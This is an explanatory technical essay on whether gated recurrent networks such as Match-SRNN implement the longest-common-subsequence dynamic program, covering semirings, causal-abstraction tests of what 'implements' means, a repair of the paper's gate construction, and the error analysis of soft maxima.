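# Whether neural sequence models implement dynamic-programming algorithms, and how to verify it

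## Dynamic programs, gated networks and what it means to implement an algorithm

Dynamic programming solves a problem by solving smaller versions of the same problem. The program computes each smaller answer once, stores it in a table, and looks it up whenever it is needed for a larger version. File-comparison tools and DNA aligners rely on this method. Neural sequence models are networks of simple numerical units that process sequences, such as sentences, and they learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. Some of these networks update their internal numbers by a rule that resembles the one for filling a dynamic-programming table, and researchers have claimed that such networks, after training, run known dynamic programs. Judging that claim requires some background on both dynamic programming and neural networks, and a clear account of what it means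 for a network to "run" a program.

### The longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a string is what remains after deleting some of its characters and keeping the rest in order. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two strings is the longest string that is a subsequence of both. *Match-SRNN* (Wan, Lan and colleagues, 2016) uses ABCDE and FACGD as its worked example. Their LCS is ACD, which has length 3.

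One could find it by trying every subsequence of the first string. Five characters have only 32 subsequences, but a hundred characters have more than 10^30. The dynamic program avoids the search by asking about prefixes. Let c[i,j] be the length of the LCS of the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. If i or j is 0, one prefix is empty and c[i,j] = 0. Otherwise

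$$c[i,j] = \max\big(c[i,j-1],\; c[i-1,j],\; c[i-1,j-1] + m[i,j]\big)$$

where m[i,j] is 1 if the i-th character of the first string equals the j-th character of the second, and 0 if not. This fixed rule is the recurrence. Its three terms cover everything that can happen to the last character of each prefix: the best subsequence does without the second string's last character, or does without the first string's, or pairs the two, which earns an extra 1 and requires them to be equal. (When they differ the third term is still there, but it never exceeds the other two, so it does no harm.)

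Each entry of the table, or cell, needs only its neighbours to the left, above, and diagonally up and to the left. Filling the rows from top to bottom, left to right, therefore always works:

| | – | F | A | C | G | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
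| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the cell where row C meets column C, the characters match and the left, upper and diagonal neighbours all hold 1, so the cell gets max(1, 1, 1 + 1) = 2. The bottom right cell holds the answer, 3. This computation fills 25 cells, and two strings of a hundred characters would require 10,000.

The table gives the length of the subsequence. The traceback recovers its letters by starting from the last cell and finding, at each step, which neighbour supplied the maximum. The 3 in the corner (row E, column D) came from above, since the cell to the left holds only 2. The 3 in row D, column D came from the diagonal, by a match, so D belongs to the answer. The path then reaches row C, column G, goes left to row C, column C (a match, C), moves diagonally to row B, column A, goes up to row A, column A (a match, A), and ends at the border. In reverse order, the matches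 are A, C, D. No cell on this route has a tie, but ties occur with other strings. For example, AB and BA have two longest common subsequences, A and B, and two equally good tracebacks, so a comparison between a network's path and the algorithm's should allow for more than one correct path.

This amounts to finding the highest-scoring path through a grid. A step right or down adds 0 to the score, a diagonal step adds 1 if the characters match and 0 if they do not, and c[i,j] is the highest score of any path from the top left corner to that cell. Edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, can be computed on the same grid. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, present its table as a graph with the same three moves into each cell.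 Each step adds 1, except a diagonal step on a match, which adds 0, and the recurrence takes the minimum.

### Best paths and probability sums: the semiring

The five-by-five grid has 1,683 routes from corner to corner, and the table accounts for all of them without listing any. This works because a + max(b, c) = max(a + b, a + c). If two routes meet at a junction and continue together, the rest of the path adds the same amount to both, so the better one stays better and the program can discard the other.

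Ordinary arithmetic has the same property, since a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c. A semiring is a set of values with two such operations: ⊕, which merges alternatives, and ⊗, which extends a path by one step and distributes over ⊕. Both are associative, ⊕ is also commutative, and each has a neutral element. Combining any value with the neutral element of ⊕ using ⊗ gives that neutral element. The two semirings that matter most here are max-plus, where ⊕ is the maximum and ⊗ is addition, and plus-times, where ⊕ is addition and ⊗ is multiplication.

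The LCS recurrence in this notation is

$$c[i,j] = c[i,j-1] \;\oplus\; c[i-1,j] \;\oplus\; \big(c[i-1,j-1] \otimes w[i,j]\big)$$

with the neutral element of ⊗ along the border. Read it in max-plus, with w = 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the last cell holds the length of the LCS. Read it in plus-times, with every w equal to 1, and the last cell holds 1,683, the number of routes. Put probabilities on the steps and the same kind of program returns the total probability of all routes.

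Vieira (2023), in *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, describes this as a separation of concerns in which the program's rules define which paths exist and the choice of semiring determines how to score and combine them. The traceback fits in too, since each value can be a pair of a score and a pointer to where the score came from. In speech recognition, for example, a recogniser has to add up the probabilities of all the ways a text could line up with a recording. Chang, Hwang and Siohan (2023), in *Revisiting the Entropy Semiring for Neural Speech Recognition*, give an example with three text tokens and four acoustic ones, which has 35 alignments but only 31 transitions between junctions. The number of alignments grows exponentially with the length of the input, while the number of transitions grows only as the product of the two lengths. They also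 prove that on any graph without cycles, in any semiring, one pass over the junctions gives the same result as scoring every path separately and combining the scores. *Dynamic programming by polymorphic semiring algebraic shortcut fusion* (2021) derives a similar theorem, starting from a semiring whose values are sets of paths.

The pattern of information flow in a neural network therefore doesn't fully determine which algorithm it implements. Two networks could pass information across the same grid along the same three routes, but one could compute a best path while the other sums over all paths.

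### Recurrent networks and gates

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable constants, its weights. During training, an optimisation procedure runs the network on examples, measures the error, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it (gradient descent). A recurrent network applies one such function again and again along a sequence. It keeps a list of numbers called the state, and at step t it computes the new state from the old one and the next input:

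$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A recurrent network applies the same function f, with the same weights, at every step. It therefore already has the basic structure of a dynamic program, in which a fixed rule computes each result using earlier ones.

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 by which the network multiplies a signal, so that 0 blocks the signal and 1 lets all of it through. The network computes its gates afresh at each step, usually with the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which squeezes any number into that range. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a compact gated design now known as the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Its equations are

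$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$
$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The W's and U's are tables of weights, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. The reset gate r sets how much of the old state goes into a proposal for the new one. The update gate z then mixes old state and proposal. If an entry of the old state is 0.2, the proposal is 0.8 and the gate is 0.9, the new entry is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. With the gate at exactly 1 the unit would take the proposal whole, and with the gate at 0 it would copy the old value untouched. (Conventions differ. These equations follow *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), where z multiplies the proposal; in the original z multiplies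 the old state. Anyone reading gate values out of a network has to check which way round they are.)

In preliminary experiments, Cho and colleagues got no meaningful result from a plain tanh unit without gates. Gates are relevant here because a gate close to 0 or 1 behaves like a choice between two values, and the maximum in the LCS recurrence also chooses between values. The GRU has only one predecessor to draw on, while an LCS cell has three. Wan and colleagues supplied the other two by extending the GRU to a grid.

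### Softmax and attention

Choosing among more than two candidates calls for more than a single gate. The usual device is the softmax, a function that turns any list of scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{l} e^{\beta s_l}}$$

The factor β is the sharpness. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a sharpness of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a sharpness of 5 raises the first weight to 0.993. Many networks have no explicit β but can get the same effect by learning larger scores. The GRU's update gate is a softmax over two candidates with scores a and 0, which gives them weights σ(a) and 1 − σ(a).

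Attention, the main operation of the transformer architecture behind current language models, applies the softmax across a sequence. Each position in the sequence produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the network compares that position's query with the keys of the positions available to it (in most language models, itself and the earlier ones), which gives one score per position. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Suppose three positions have the values 10, 20 and 30 and the scores 2, 1 and 0. At a sharpness of 1, the result is about 14.2, a blend of the three values. At a sharpness of 5, it is about 10.07, which is nearly a lookup of the first value.

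Theorists often simplify attention to the "hard" kind, which picks exactly one position. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that theories built on hard attention wrongly predict that transformers will struggle to take a majority vote over a string of zeros and ones, a task that real transformers learn. Averaging over all positions works well for counting, but dynamic programs in max-plus need selection, which a soft average provides only to the extent that its weights are sharp.

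### Three meanings of "implements"

Suppose someone claims that a network trained on pairs of strings implements the LCS algorithm. The weakest reading of this claim is output match: the network gives the same answers as the algorithm on some stated set of inputs. State match also requires that a fixed procedure can read the algorithm's intermediate values (its cells) from the network's internal values. Causal match further requires that changing the internal value that represents a cell changes the network's output in the same way that changing the cell would change the algorithm's answer.

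Even under the weakest reading, whether a model implements an algorithm depends on the set of inputs considered. Counting the letters that two strings share gives the correct LCS length of 3 for ABCDE and FACGD without using a table. For ABC and CBA it also gives 3, but the LCS has length 1. A shortcut is a computation like this one, which is right on the inputs tested but differs from the one claimed.

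Three hypothetical networks could all be right on every pair of five-letter strings, so that no further testing on such pairs could tell them apart. Network P goes through all 32 subsequences of the first string and keeps the longest that also occurs in the second. It has output match, but unlike the dynamic program, it never computes the LCS length for the prefixes ABC and FACG. Network Q does what P does and also has spare units that fill in the whole LCS table but have no connection leading to the output. A probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from internal values, would recover all 25 cells from Q. The probe has to be simple because every cell is a function of the two strings, so a powerful enough probe could compute the table from any network that retains its input, including P. Network R fills the table and takes its answer from the last cell.

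Overwriting one cell of the table distinguishes Q from R. For ABCDE and FACGD, the cell for ABC and FACG holds 2. Replacing it with 3, the value it would hold if the second string were ABCGD, and rerunning the recurrence from there changes the last cell from 3 to 4. Replacing it with 0 changes the last cell to 2. Changing the cell for A and FACGD from 1 to 0 instead leaves the last cell at 3, because the change doesn't affect any later cell. A network with causal match has to output 4, 2 and 3 in these tests. R does, but Q outputs 3 each time because its output doesn't depend on its table. R's output of 4 is especially strong evidence, because 4 is the wrong answer for these two strings and could hardly come from anywhere but the altered cell.

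Small networks trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2) give the same answers, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms among them. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "Clock" networks multiply the coordinates of the two inputs to get their combined angle, while the "Pizza" networks average the two points and work out which slice of the disc the average falls in. How different these algorithms are depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both as instances of a single, more abstract procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem. Anyone claiming that a network implements an algorithm therefore has to specify which intermediate values count, which for the LCS are the cells of the table.

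Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the gap between state match and causal match with a task on four binary inputs. A circuit must decide whether the first pair and the second pair show the same relation, both equal or both unequal. One circuit computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. A second circuit also computes whether the first pair is equal, but gets its output from a separate unit that works directly on all four inputs. The two circuits always give the same output, but flipping the internal value for the first pair changes the output of only the first circuit. Geiger and colleagues adopt an account of representation in which an internal value represents a property only if it carries information about that property and the system uses that information. Probes test the first condition,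 and interventions test the second.

Geiger and colleagues also give causal match a formal statement. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. Then, for every permitted change i,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

This means that if we change the network, run it and translate the result, we get the same thing as if we translate the change and then run the algorithm with it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) builds on an equivalent idea and, for the strongest version, also requires every possible change to the algorithm to have a counterpart in the network.

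Whether a network matches an algorithm under intervention then depends on which translations one allows. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that arbitrary nonlinear one-to-one translations can map any network onto any algorithm, which would make the claim trivial. It also shows that even linear translations can mislead. In its example, a language model correctly makes verbs agree in number with their subjects. An added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior. But a translation that mixes this neuron's direction in equal parts with the direction that controls number produces a combined "feature" that takes its value from gender and changes the verb from singular to plural. Swapping that feature between sentences makes gender appear to control number. The paper concludes that matching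 the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network. Causal match is still the strongest of the three claims, and it deserves the most trust when the translation is simple and was fixed before anyone looked at the results.

### "Can" and "does"

People also often say that an architecture implements an algorithm when they mean that some setting of its weights would make it run the algorithm. A proof of this typically constructs the weights by hand, so it doesn't show that a particular trained network runs the algorithm. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) states that its theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether gradient-based training would find them. In recurrent networks, the training signal can shrink to almost nothing over long sequences. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions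 And We Should Leverage This* (2025) points out that some functions these networks can express may therefore be impossible to learn from any realistic starting point.

Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against what small transformers learn. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. For example, three of the theories class parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones) as easy, but the transformers could not fit even the training examples. This suggests an obstacle in the training process rather than in the architecture.

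It is safer to reason from what a network cannot do. If no setting of the weights could hold the table or carry out the steps, the trained network does not run the algorithm, however good its answers on short inputs. The proof has to be about the real architecture, though. Another of the seven theories leaves out attention that depends on content and so predicts that a certain multi-step retrieval task is hard, but small transformers learned it. When suitable weights do exist, training may still have produced something else, such as a shortcut. A resemblance between a network's update rule and the LCS recurrence is therefore evidence only about what the network can do. Establishing output match, state match or causal match requires separate measurements on the trained network.

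## A gated network whose update has the form of the LCS recurrence

The claim that a trained network can run the LCS algorithm comes from Match-SRNN, which Wan and colleagues built to judge how well two texts match, such as a question and a proposed answer. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, each with one real answer and four distractors, the network ranked the real answer first 78.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for BM25, a standard formula based on shared words. Wan and colleagues also argue that a simplified version of the network can approximate the LCS dynamic program. Others have repeated the claim, including a survey, *Matching Algorithms* (2021), which describes Match-SRNN as approximating a dynamic programming process. The original argument is short and gives no weights. Working out the weights shows that the argument needs a repair and is correct once repaired.

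### From words to a matching score

Match-SRNN works on prefixes, as the LCS program does. For "The cat sat on the mat" and "The dog played balls on the floor", the state at row 3, column 4 represents how "The cat sat" relates to "The dog played balls". The network computes this state from the states for three shorter prefix pairs and from the last words of the two prefixes, "sat" and "balls".

The comparison of single words comes first. Each word has a vector, a list of 50 numbers in the question-answering experiments. If x is the vector of word i in one text and y is that of word j in the other, the network computes c scores for the pair, of which the k-th is

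$$s^{(k)}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; x^{\mathsf T} T_k\, y + a_k \cdot x + b_k \cdot y + e_k\big)$$

The table T_k holds one weight for each pair of entries, one from x and one from y, and the first term sums the weighted products. The lists a_k and b_k weight the entries of x and y separately, and e_k is a constant. The c scores form the list s_ij, and training determines what each one measures.

A two-dimensional version of the GRU then sweeps over the grid from the top left. With three earlier states to draw on instead of one, it needs more gates. Write q for the list that joins the upper, left and diagonal states and s_ij. The unit computes

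$$r_p = \sigma\big(W^{(r_p)} q + b^{(r_p)}\big), \quad p = l, t, d$$
$$z'_p = W^{(z_p)} q + b^{(z_p)}, \quad p = i, l, t, d$$
$$(z_i, z_l, z_t, z_d) = \mathrm{softmax}(z'_i, z'_l, z'_t, z'_d)$$
$$h'_{ij} = \phi\big(W s_{ij} + U(r \odot [h_{i,j-1},\, h_{i-1,j},\, h_{i-1,j-1}]) + b\big)$$
$$h_{ij} = z_l \odot h_{i,j-1} + z_t \odot h_{i-1,j} + z_d \odot h_{i-1,j-1} + z_i \odot h'_{ij}$$

The letters l, t and d stand for left, top and diagonal. The i in z_i stands for "input" and has nothing to do with the row number. Each neighbour has its own reset gate r, and the four update gates z mix the three neighbours with the candidate h′, the proposal for the new state. The softmax acts on each dimension of the state separately, so in a ten-dimensional state each dimension can favour a different neighbour. Once the sweep reaches the bottom right corner, a linear function turns the last state into the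 matching score:

$$M = W^{(s)} h_{mn} + b^{(s)}$$

The paper's notation has a few harmless slips. It puts stray transposes on q and r, and in one example a diagonal step from (5,4) lands on (3,3) instead of (4,3). One mismatch between the prose and the equations does matter for the LCS claim. The introduction pairs the gate z_i with the word comparison s_ij, but in the equations z_i admits the candidate h′, which can also depend on all three neighbours.

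The paper also doesn't specify the function φ, and this choice matters too. Cho and colleagues used tanh in the original GRU, and the MatchZoo library uses tanh by default in its version of the two-dimensional unit.

### The reduction to LCS

Wan and colleagues simplify this network in three ways to get to the LCS. They replace the learned word comparison with the match indicator m[i,j] from the LCS recurrence, and they shrink the state to a single number. They also disable the reset gates because, they argue, the length of an LCS accumulates over the whole history. In Cho and colleagues' design, a reset gate near 0 keeps the past out of the candidate, so "disabled" should mean fixed at 1, with all three neighbours available to the candidate. The simplified network has 27 adjustable numbers: 20 for the four update gates, five for the candidate and two for the final score.

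The paper then pairs the terms of the two update rules:

| LCS recurrence | Gated update |
|---|---|
| c[i,j−1] | z_l · h[i,j−1] |
| c[i−1,j] | z_t · h[i−1,j] |
| c[i−1,j−1] + m[i,j] | z_d · h[i−1,j−1] + z_i · h′[i,j] |

Because the gates come from a softmax, they can approximate the maximum. With suitable parameters, the last gated term can approximate the sum of the diagonal value and the match indicator.

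As written, these two statements conflict. A softmax behaves like a maximum when one gate is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. But if the candidate is just the match indicator, adding it to the diagonal value requires both z_d and z_i to equal 1, which is impossible because the four gates sum to 1.

In the LCS table for ABCDE and FACGD, the three neighbours of the cell where row C meets column C all hold 1, and the candidate is also 1. The gates take a weighted average of these four ones, so the result is 1 whatever the gate values are, but the correct entry is 2.

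A weighted average never exceeds its largest input, so whenever a new entry must be larger than all three of its neighbours, the candidate must be at least as large as that entry. There are two simple ways to arrange this.

### Adding inside the candidate

One repair moves the addition into the candidate. Set φ(x) = x, give the diagonal neighbour and the match indicator weights of 1, and give everything else a weight of 0. The candidate is then

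$$h'_{ij} = h_{i-1,j-1} + m[i,j]$$

This is already the whole third option of the recurrence, so the diagonal gate has no work left to do. A bias of −20 on its score keeps it below one part in a billion. The other three scores should rank the options by size, which the softmax does not do unless the weights make it. Setting each score to β times the corresponding option is enough:

$$z'_l = \beta\, h_{i,j-1}, \qquad z'_t = \beta\, h_{i-1,j}, \qquad z'_i = \beta\,(h_{i-1,j-1} + m[i,j])$$

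All of these are linear functions of q, so the architecture allows them. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three options, the cell now outputs

$$h_{ij} = \frac{a_1 e^{\beta a_1} + a_2 e^{\beta a_2} + a_3 e^{\beta a_3}}{e^{\beta a_1} + e^{\beta a_2} + e^{\beta a_3}}$$

This is the average of the options, weighted by their softmax. In the cell for row C and column C the options are 1, 1 and 2:

| Sharpness β | Weight on the candidate | Output |
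|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 1.576 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 1.987 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 1.9999 |

The output approaches the correct value of 2 from below, and the remaining error depends on β and on how far apart the options are. A rectifier, φ(x) = max(0, x), works equally well here because LCS table entries are never negative.

Other weights can produce the same table. On a match, the candidate can be the diagonal value h plus 2, with the input gate and the diagonal gate both at one half. The average of h and h + 2 is h + 1, as the recurrence requires. This matters to anyone who wants to read the algorithm's path from the gates, because a diagonal step appears as an open input gate and a closed diagonal gate under the first set of weights, but as two half-open gates under the second.

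The gates in the first version work with any large β and any strongly negative bias, but the candidate's weight on the diagonal neighbour must be very close to 1. If it is 1.01, a run of 100 matches along the diagonal produces a count of about 170.

### Admitting a large constant

The other repair stays closer to the paper's introduction, in which the new-input gate admits only information about the current pair of symbols. Let the candidate be a large number K on a match and 0 otherwise. On a match, the input gate opens to 1/K and the diagonal gate takes the rest:

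$$h_{ij} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right) h_{i-1,j-1} + \tfrac{1}{K}\cdot K = h_{i-1,j-1} + 1 - \frac{h_{i-1,j-1}}{K}$$

With K = 100, the cell for row C and column C gets 1.99, and the cell for the next match on the path, between the two D's, gets 2.97.

The following scores produce those gates, with G well above β:

$$z'_i = G(2m - 1), \qquad z'_d = G(2m - 1) + \ln(K - 1)$$
$$z'_l = \beta\,(h_{i,j-1} - h_{i-1,j-1}), \qquad z'_t = \beta\,(h_{i-1,j} - h_{i-1,j-1})$$

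On a match, the first two scores are far above the others, and the logarithm splits the weight between the diagonal and the candidate in the ratio K − 1 to 1. On a mismatch, those two scores fall to around −G, so the choice is between the left and upper neighbours.

The error term h/K grows with the count. After n matches in a row the state is K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ), which never reaches K. For K = 100, the state is 9.56 after ten matches and 63.4 after a hundred. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) describes the same pattern in an ordinary GRU, which has to count in smaller and smaller steps to avoid erasing its existing count.

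Although the steps shrink, the state still rises with every match, so a larger count always has a larger state and the maximum picks the same neighbour as before. The result is the LCS table on a nonlinear scale. The final score is linear and can't correct for this. To keep the error below one half for a common subsequence of 100 letters, K has to be about 10,000.

### What a bounded activation does

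Both repairs so far let the candidate exceed 1. A tanh candidate stays below 1, and since every state is an average of earlier states and a candidate, every state in the grid does too. The network then has to store the table's values in a smaller range, and the final linear function scales them back up.

For the large-constant repair this is easy. The candidate is close to 1 on a match, the input gate is still 1/K, and every state is the earlier one divided by K. The repair that adds inside the candidate is harder, because tanh is close to linear only near zero. Suppose each match should add 0.01. The recurrence h → tanh(h + 0.01) never gets past about 0.305, so the computed LCS length would level off near 30, however long the strings were. With steps of 0.0001, an LCS length of 100 is computed as 99.9. But the options in each cell then differ by only 0.0001, so the sharpness has to be 10,000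 times larger to separate them equally well.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, analyse the same limit in the ordinary GRU. The GRU interpolates between its old state and a tanh candidate, which keeps the state between −1 and 1, so with finite precision it cannot count without bound. To count up to some limit, it has to hold its gates at precise intermediate values, which Weiss et al. expect to be hard to find and maintain in training. The gate of 1/K is one such value.

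Weiss and colleagues compare the GRU with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older gated design with the update

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

The LSTM's gates f and i are independent, so both can be 1 at once, and the unit then adds the new value to the old one without scaling either. An LSTM and a GRU were trained to recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM remained correct up to 256 of each letter. The GRU started accepting strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's, well within its training range.

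Match-SRNN has the same weakness if φ is tanh, since its four gates interpolate among four values instead of two. A rectifier removes the bound, but Weiss and colleagues note that recurrent networks with rectifiers are known to be hard to train because their gradients can explode. The sensitivity to a weight of 1.01 is a small example of the same instability.

Match-SRNN has to use a single softmax both to select a neighbour and to add 1. A different grid unit would avoid the conflict. *Cells in Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) proposes a cell that first takes a weighted average of the preceding states and then applies the ordinary LSTM update to the result. If such a cell also received the diagonal state, it could select a neighbour with one set of gates and add 1 with another, which would separate the two operations of the max-plus semiring.

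### How little LCS asks of the maximum

The large-constant repair never gives a wrong answer, even though the recurrence takes a maximum over all three options and the repair ignores the left and upper neighbours on every match.

Adding one character to a string can lengthen its LCS with another string by at most 1. To see why, take the new LCS and delete the match that uses the added character, if there is one. What remains is a common subsequence of the old strings. The left and upper neighbours each differ from the diagonal one by a single added character, so each holds either the diagonal value or the diagonal value plus 1. On a match the third option is the diagonal value plus 1, and neither neighbour can beat it. On a mismatch the third option is the bare diagonal value, which cannot beat either neighbour. The recurrence therefore splits into cases:

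$$c[i,j] = \begin{cases} c[i-1,j-1] + 1 & \text{on a match} \\ \max(c[i,j-1],\; c[i-1,j]) & \text{on a mismatch} \end{cases}$$

*Extensive Simulations for Longest Common Subsequences* gives this form and the three-way maximum as equivalent ways to write the rule. Neighbouring entries in a row or column differ by 0 or 1. *Algorithms in the Ultra-Wide Word Model* (2014) describes an algorithm that stores these differences instead of the lengths, which saves memory and lets it process more cells at once.

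The recurrence takes a maximum only on mismatches, where the two numbers are equal or differ by 1. In the table for ABCDE and FACGD, 3 of the 25 cells are matches. In another 10, the left and upper neighbours are equal, so any weighted average of the two is correct. Only the remaining 12 cells require selecting the larger neighbour.

The rule becomes even simpler if one subtracts the diagonal value from everything. Each neighbour is then 0 or 1, as is the match indicator, and the maximum in the LCS recurrence becomes the logical "or" of these three numbers. The new entry exceeds the diagonal one by 1 if at least one of them is 1, and equals it otherwise.

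So a network that fills in LCS tables correctly may not be able to take maxima in general. Graded word similarities, which the full Match-SRNN uses, would distinguish the two abilities. Suppose identical words score 1 and the pair "sat" and "sit" scores 0.4, and compare the one-word text "sat" with "sat sit". In the last cell, the left neighbour holds 1 from pairing the two copies of "sat". A rule that takes the diagonal whenever two words are similar would pair "sat" with "sit" and return only 0.4. The version that adds inside the candidate compares all three options, and at β = 10 it returns 0.998.

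### Existence and training

The repaired construction proves that, for any maximum string length and any positive error bound, the simplified Match-SRNN's 27 weights can be set so that the network runs the LCS program within that bound. With those weights, it also has state match and causal match within the same bound.

Training might not find these weights, or keep them even if it starts from them. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) took recurrent networks that already solved their tasks perfectly and continued training them. With gradient descent, on three tasks that involve counting letters or brackets, the error on test strings rose in every case, from at most 0.8% above the theoretical optimum to between 0.1% and 5.0% above it. The largest increases came with a penalty on the size of the weights, a common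 precaution against overfitting. Without the penalty, the error never rose by more than 0.2 percentage points. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) had found a similar problem with an LSTM built to count correctly. That network became an optimum only when the objective was the number of bits needed to write down the network and the data.

These results only partly apply to the LCS. The networks in those experiments predicted the next symbol in random strings. A finite sample of such strings never matches the true frequencies exactly, so a network can lower its training error by fitting the sample's deviations from them. But two strings fully determine the length of their LCS. With a suitably scaled target, the construction's squared error on the training pairs approaches zero, the minimum possible, as β grows. A penalty on large weights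 would still penalize the construction, because it needs a large β.

Gradient descent from random weights may still not find weights that implement the LCS recurrence. Match-SRNN's squared-error objective compares only the final score with the correct answer, so a shortcut that gives correct scores on the training strings would do equally well. Wan and colleagues trained the simplified network on random strings over ten letters, and their evidence that it learned the algorithm comes from its states and gates after training.

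## How softmax gates and attention approximate the maximum

The repaired Match-SRNN replaces the maximum with a softmax-weighted average of its options. Programs that add up probabilities over all alignments, like those in speech recognition, use log-sum-exp instead, which overestimates the maximum where the weighted average underestimates it. The difference between the two is small in a single cell but can become very large by the end of a big table.

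### Two soft maxima

Take options x₁, …, xₙ and let p₁, …, pₙ be their softmax weights at sharpness β. The weighted mean M and the log-sum-exp L are

$$M = \sum_k p_k\, x_k \qquad\qquad L = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \sum_k e^{\beta x_k}$$

with natural logarithms throughout. M is an average, so it can't exceed the largest option. L can't fall below the largest option, because the sum contains that option's own term and the other terms are positive.

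The distance between them follows from the definition of the weights. Taking logarithms gives log p_k = βx_k − βL. Multiplying by p_k and adding up over k gives

$$L = M + \frac{H}{\beta}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

H is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. It ranges from 0, when one option has all the weight, to log n, when all n options have equal weight. The true maximum lies between M and L. M's undershoot and L's overshoot add up to exactly H/β, so each is at most (log n)/β.

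For the options 3, 2 and 2:

| Sharpness β | Log-sum-exp | Weighted mean | H/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 3.003 | 2.987 | 0.016 |

At β = 5, the weighted mean's error is about five times that of log-sum-exp. In general, a score that is d below the maximum raises log-sum-exp by about e^(−βd)/β and lowers the weighted mean by about d·e^(−βd), so log-sum-exp is more accurate by a factor of about βd when βd is well above 1.

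When options tie for the maximum, as they often do in LCS tables, the ranking reverses and the weighted mean is more accurate than log-sum-exp. The weighted mean of 2, 2 and 2 is exactly 2 at any sharpness, while log-sum-exp gives 2 + (log 3)/β, or 2.22 at β = 5. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a tie among all the options is the worst case for log-sum-exp. Sharpening also helps log-sum-exp less when there is a tie. For the options 3, 3 and 2, the error of the weighted mean shrinks exponentially with β, but log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at least (log 2)/β.

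The weighted mean is exact when all options tie, so its error never reaches the bound of (log n)/β. With three options, the error is largest when the two lower values are each about 1.46/β below the highest. It is then 0.46/β, less than half of (log 3)/β.

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn which actions bring the most reward, use a variant of log-sum-exp called mellowmax, which divides the sum by n before taking the logarithm. Mellowmax is exact when all n values are equal but undershoots the maximum otherwise. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) found in simulations that the weighted mean approaches the maximum faster than mellowmax does. This is because, by the entropy identity, the weighted mean exceeds mellowmax by (log n − H)/β, which is never negative.

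*Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (2017) points out that mellowmax, unlike the weighted mean, is a non-expansion, meaning that it never magnifies a difference between two sets of inputs. With two options, the weighted mean can magnify small errors by up to about 20%. It can also fall when an option rises, which a true maximum and log-sum-exp never do. At β = 1, the weighted mean of 3 and 0 is 2.86, but raising the 0 to 1 lowers the result to 2.76, because the smaller option's extra weight lowers the mean more than its extra value raises it.

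### How the error grows through a table

Log-sum-exp and addition form a semiring, which is plus-times in disguise: replace every score s by e^(βs), multiply and add, and take the logarithm at the end. The last cell of an LCS table filled this way holds

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \sum_{\text{routes}} e^{\beta\,\cdot\,\text{score of route}}$$

The excess over the best score is at most the logarithm of the number of routes, divided by β. Of the 1,683 routes through the grid for ABCDE and FACGD, just one scores 3. Another 36 score 2, 352 score 1 and 1,294 score 0. Filling the same table with the weighted mean gives quite different numbers:

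| Sharpness β | Last cell, log-sum-exp | Last cell, weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 2.92 |
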